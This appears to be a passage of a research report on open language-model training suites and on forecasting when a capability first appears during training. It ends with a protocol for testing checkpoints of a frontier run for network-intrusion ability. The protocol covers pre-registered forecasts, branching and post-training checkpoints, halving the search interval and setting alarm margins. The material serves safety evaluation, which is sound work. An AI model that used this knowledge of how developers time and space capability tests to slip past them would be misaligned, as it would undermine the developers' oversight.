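DataDecide has three seeds, but they are harder to use than the table suggests. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compares them at matched steps, several of which fall before the scheduled end of the run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that all three seeds reach the full 100 billion tokens at one billion parameters. For two smaller sizes, it uses an earlier step that every run reached. Comparing those earlier checkpoints with the finished larger models would bring back the problem of unfinished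 schedules.

*Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, announces the newest suite, five models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that were all trained with one recipe and are meant as a modern Pythia. Their average score on a collection of benchmarks rises from 27.4 at the smallest size to 56.5 at the largest. A trend fitted to the four smaller models predicted the fifth model's score to within 0.3 points. This is a clear success for forecasting a finished model, although the extrapolation was short, since the largest model used nearly four times the compute of the next largest. PyTorchKR's estimates of training time imply that compute grows about a hundredfold across the suite, so the average score rises by roughly 14 or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute between finished models. Scoring the checkpoints in the same way would show whether scores also rose at that rate during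 each run.

Olmicro's design makes that easier. In each of its three stages, Ai2 lowered the learning rate to zero, then started the next stage from the parameters alone with a fresh optimizer. Researchers can therefore begin the second stage from any first-stage checkpoint, which amounts to finishing a branch. The finished models are harder to compare because they differ in data mixture as well as size. The first stage gives every size about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the later two add a fixed 200 billion tokens. Those two stages make up 32% of the smallest model's training and 4% of the largest's, according to PyTorchKR's figures.

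Commercial model families can have a similar hidden problem. PyTorchKR notes that the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models learned partly from the outputs of larger teacher models. Comparing sizes within such a family mixes the effect of size with the influence of the teacher.

Delphi, from the open research project Marin, includes the largest dense model of the 2026 suites. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* describes Delphi's repeated runs as ranging from 1.2 to 160 billion tokens. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* documents one model trained on about one token per parameter, a ratio that most runs pass very early in training. The recipe adjusts the learning rate to the planned length of each run, so this model is a good comparator for an early checkpoint from a longer run of the same size. The post-training evidence is thin. In *Delphi 25B SimpleRL Math*, WillHeld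 reports one reinforcement learning run on the model with 25 billion parameters, which afterwards solved about 29% of harder competition problems. A single run can't show how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with model size.

Olmo 3 is better for studying post-training, although it has only two sizes. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter article by one of the model's developers, lists training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints among the materials released. Ai2's *Olmo 3* calls the whole development sequence the "model flow". Ai2 developed three lines from the smaller base model, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation and one that applies reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. *Represented but misread* (2026) used these lines to follow changes during post-training. Since all three start from the same parameters, differences between them can't come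 from size or pretraining.

*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also repeats part of the 7-billion-parameter run, which is rare at that size. The team retrained the model through its second stage with different software and hardware, and matched the original on held-out tests. This shows that the training recipe transfers to a different setup. It is weaker evidence of how much results vary by chance, because a team trying to match an existing run will treat a mismatch as a fault and fix it.

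A suite can have hundreds of checkpoints and still miss the relevant part of a run. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) needed checkpoints from around step 1,000 and rejected several suites for lacking them. Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first stage, and SmolLM3's are about 94 billion tokens apart. The later stages of Olmo 3 have better coverage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 12 checkpoints from the second stage and nine from the third.

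No single suite in the table offers repeated seeds, finished branches and post-trained models across a wide range of sizes. Anyone who wants all of these has to combine suites, which brings differences in recipe back into the comparison. Larger open models may follow. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes software that can train mixture-of-experts models with up to about a trillion parameters and is part of the system behind the next generation of Olmo.

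### Signals inside the network

A developer would have more warning of an ability if the same change inside the network came before it at every model size. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for such a signal. He trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication, with three levels of difficulty each. He counted a task as acquired once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

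The most promising signal was RankMe, which measures how many independent directions a network's internal states use. Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the model, collected the states of its last layer and calculated

RankMe = exp(−Σ *s*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the share of the *i*-th direction in the total (technically, its singular value divided by the sum of all of them). If the states vary along one direction only, RankMe is 1, and if they vary equally along ten, it is 10. In every model it fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. On addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, which he classed as hard, the fall came before the ability at all six sizes.

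This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because RankMe fell within the first 1,000 steps on every task, and the hard tasks are by definition the ones that models acquired later. Any fixed point early in training, such as step 1,000, would have preceded them just as reliably. A useful precursor should also be absent when the ability isn't coming, and the evidence is against this. Billa tested one hard task, a set of logical ordering puzzles, on Pythia models. RankMe fell at about step 32 in the model with 2.8 billion parameters, which reached 24% accuracy by step 50,000 and 50% by the end of training. It fell at the same step in the model with 410 million parameters, whose accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%.

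Billa concludes that the signal shows whether an ability is coming but not when it will arrive relative to others. The Pythia comparison casts doubt on whether the signal shows even that an ability is coming. He acknowledges that one such task is too few, and that his own tasks are much simpler than natural language.

Linear probes provided a different kind of warning. Just before the 85-million-parameter model learned to reverse five digits, it got no problems right, yet a probe could read the correct next digit from its internal states 77% of the time. The first figure measures whole answers and the second measures single digits, and 77% accuracy on each digit would get all five right only about 27% of the time. The probe may also have learned some of the task itself. Still, the result shows that relevant information was present in the model before the model used it.

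The log probability the model assigns to the correct answer is a simpler measure that may work as well as an internal signal, and it needs no access to the network's states. It passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. Any internal signal should have to outperform it. Neither type of measure has been shown to predict a dangerous capability in a frontier model. A developer could easily record both, but has no grounds for skipping behavioural tests because an internal signal shows no change.

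### Testing a forecast for one dangerous capability

Billa's runs also allow a small test of forecasting *when* an ability appears. The table gives the step at which each size acquired the middle level of the three hard tasks. The last column is this report's forecast for the largest model, based on a power law in parameter count fitted to the five smaller models.

| Task | 405,000 | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | 25 million | 85 million | 151 million | Forecast |
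|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5,700 | 3,100 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,500 | 3,200 |
| Multiplication | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 | 3,300 |

The forecasts are off by about 15% at most, which is encouraging. But the largest model is less than twice the size of the next, and reusing the previous size's step as the forecast would have been closer on two of the three tasks. Making the forecasts also required knowing when the ability appeared in each smaller run, which final scores couldn't have shown because all six sizes ended up with the ability.

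Small models never become able to carry out network intrusion, so they provide no onsets to forecast from. The best substitute is probably the developer's previous frontier run. If the developer kept the checkpoints, it can finish training copies of a few, post-train them, and find out roughly when that model became able to do the task. It can then use that model's trajectory to forecast the next run, with some allowance for changes to the training recipe.

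The developer should write the forecast down before the run starts and preferably give a copy to someone outside the team. The forecast has to specify the test, the tools, the number of attempts and the success rate that counts as having the capability. Instead of a single date, it should give the probability that the capability will first appear in each part of the run, and the probability that it won't appear at all. For example, a developer might give 10% to the first quarter, 20% to the second, 30% to the third, 20% to the last and 20% to "not in this run". Reinforcement learning needs a separate forecast, in its own steps or compute, because pretraining tokens don't measure progress there.

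The developer can test rarely while the forecast shows that the capability is unlikely to be present, but should start testing often well before the date when it is most likely to appear. Saving checkpoints takes far fewer resources than running long intrusion tests on them, so the developer can save many and test few. If one test doesn't find the capability and the next one does, the developer can narrow down the onset by testing the checkpoint halfway between them and then repeatedly halving the remaining interval. Baherwani and colleagues searched Pythia's 154 checkpoints this way, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search relies on the model keeping the ability once it has it, and noisy scores can send the search in the wrong direction.

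Hard tests are slow, which limits how closely measurements can be spaced. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on the Zero Energy network, which would be nearly 2% of a 100-day training run. Training continues while the developer waits for a result, so the developer has to set the point for pausing or tightening security some margin below the threshold.

As scores approach that margin, the developer should finish a branch and give it brief post-training before testing, for the reasons given earlier. Marin's retrospective on an eight-billion-parameter model describes a precedent for lowering the learning rate at intervals to measure a model. Marin decayed the rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 over the first 200,000 steps, though it did this on the main run rather than on branches. The developer can also use the first branch to correct the scores of later checkpoints. If finishing and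 post-training raise the success rate by 12 points, any unfinished checkpoint within about 12 points of the threshold should get its own branch.

One passing result should be enough to raise the alarm. Billa's rule of three passes in a row is better for recording the onset, which is then the first of the three. In the earlier example of ten tests just below the threshold, this rule cuts the chance of a false positive from 82% to about 3%, if the fluctuations are independent.

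Afterwards the developer can score the forecast by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. If the capability appeared in the third quarter, the forecast above scores 1.20, compared with 1.61 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the five outcomes. If it appeared in the first quarter, the forecast scores 2.30, which is worse than the even spread. One run is weak evidence about a method, so the developer should score forecasts for several capabilities and over successive runs, and publish the failures as well as the successes. It should also score the forecast it would have made from finished models alone. If that forecast does as well, the developer can scale back the extra testing.

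### What finished models alone support

An outsider who has only finished models can forecast the next model's final score, provided the training recipe changes little and the prediction interval allows for differences between seeds. If a finished model has a dangerous capability, the outsider knows the model acquired it by the end of training but can't tell how early. Even if a smaller finished model that used a tenth of the compute failed the test, the larger one may already have had the capability a tenth of the way through its run.

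The outsider could defend saying, "We expect the next model to succeed in 50% to 70% of attempts when training ends, and we don't know when during training it will pass 50%." To give a date for passing 50%, the outsider would have to state the assumption that the slope within the run equals the slope between models, and support it with evidence from runs with a similar recipe on a similar task.
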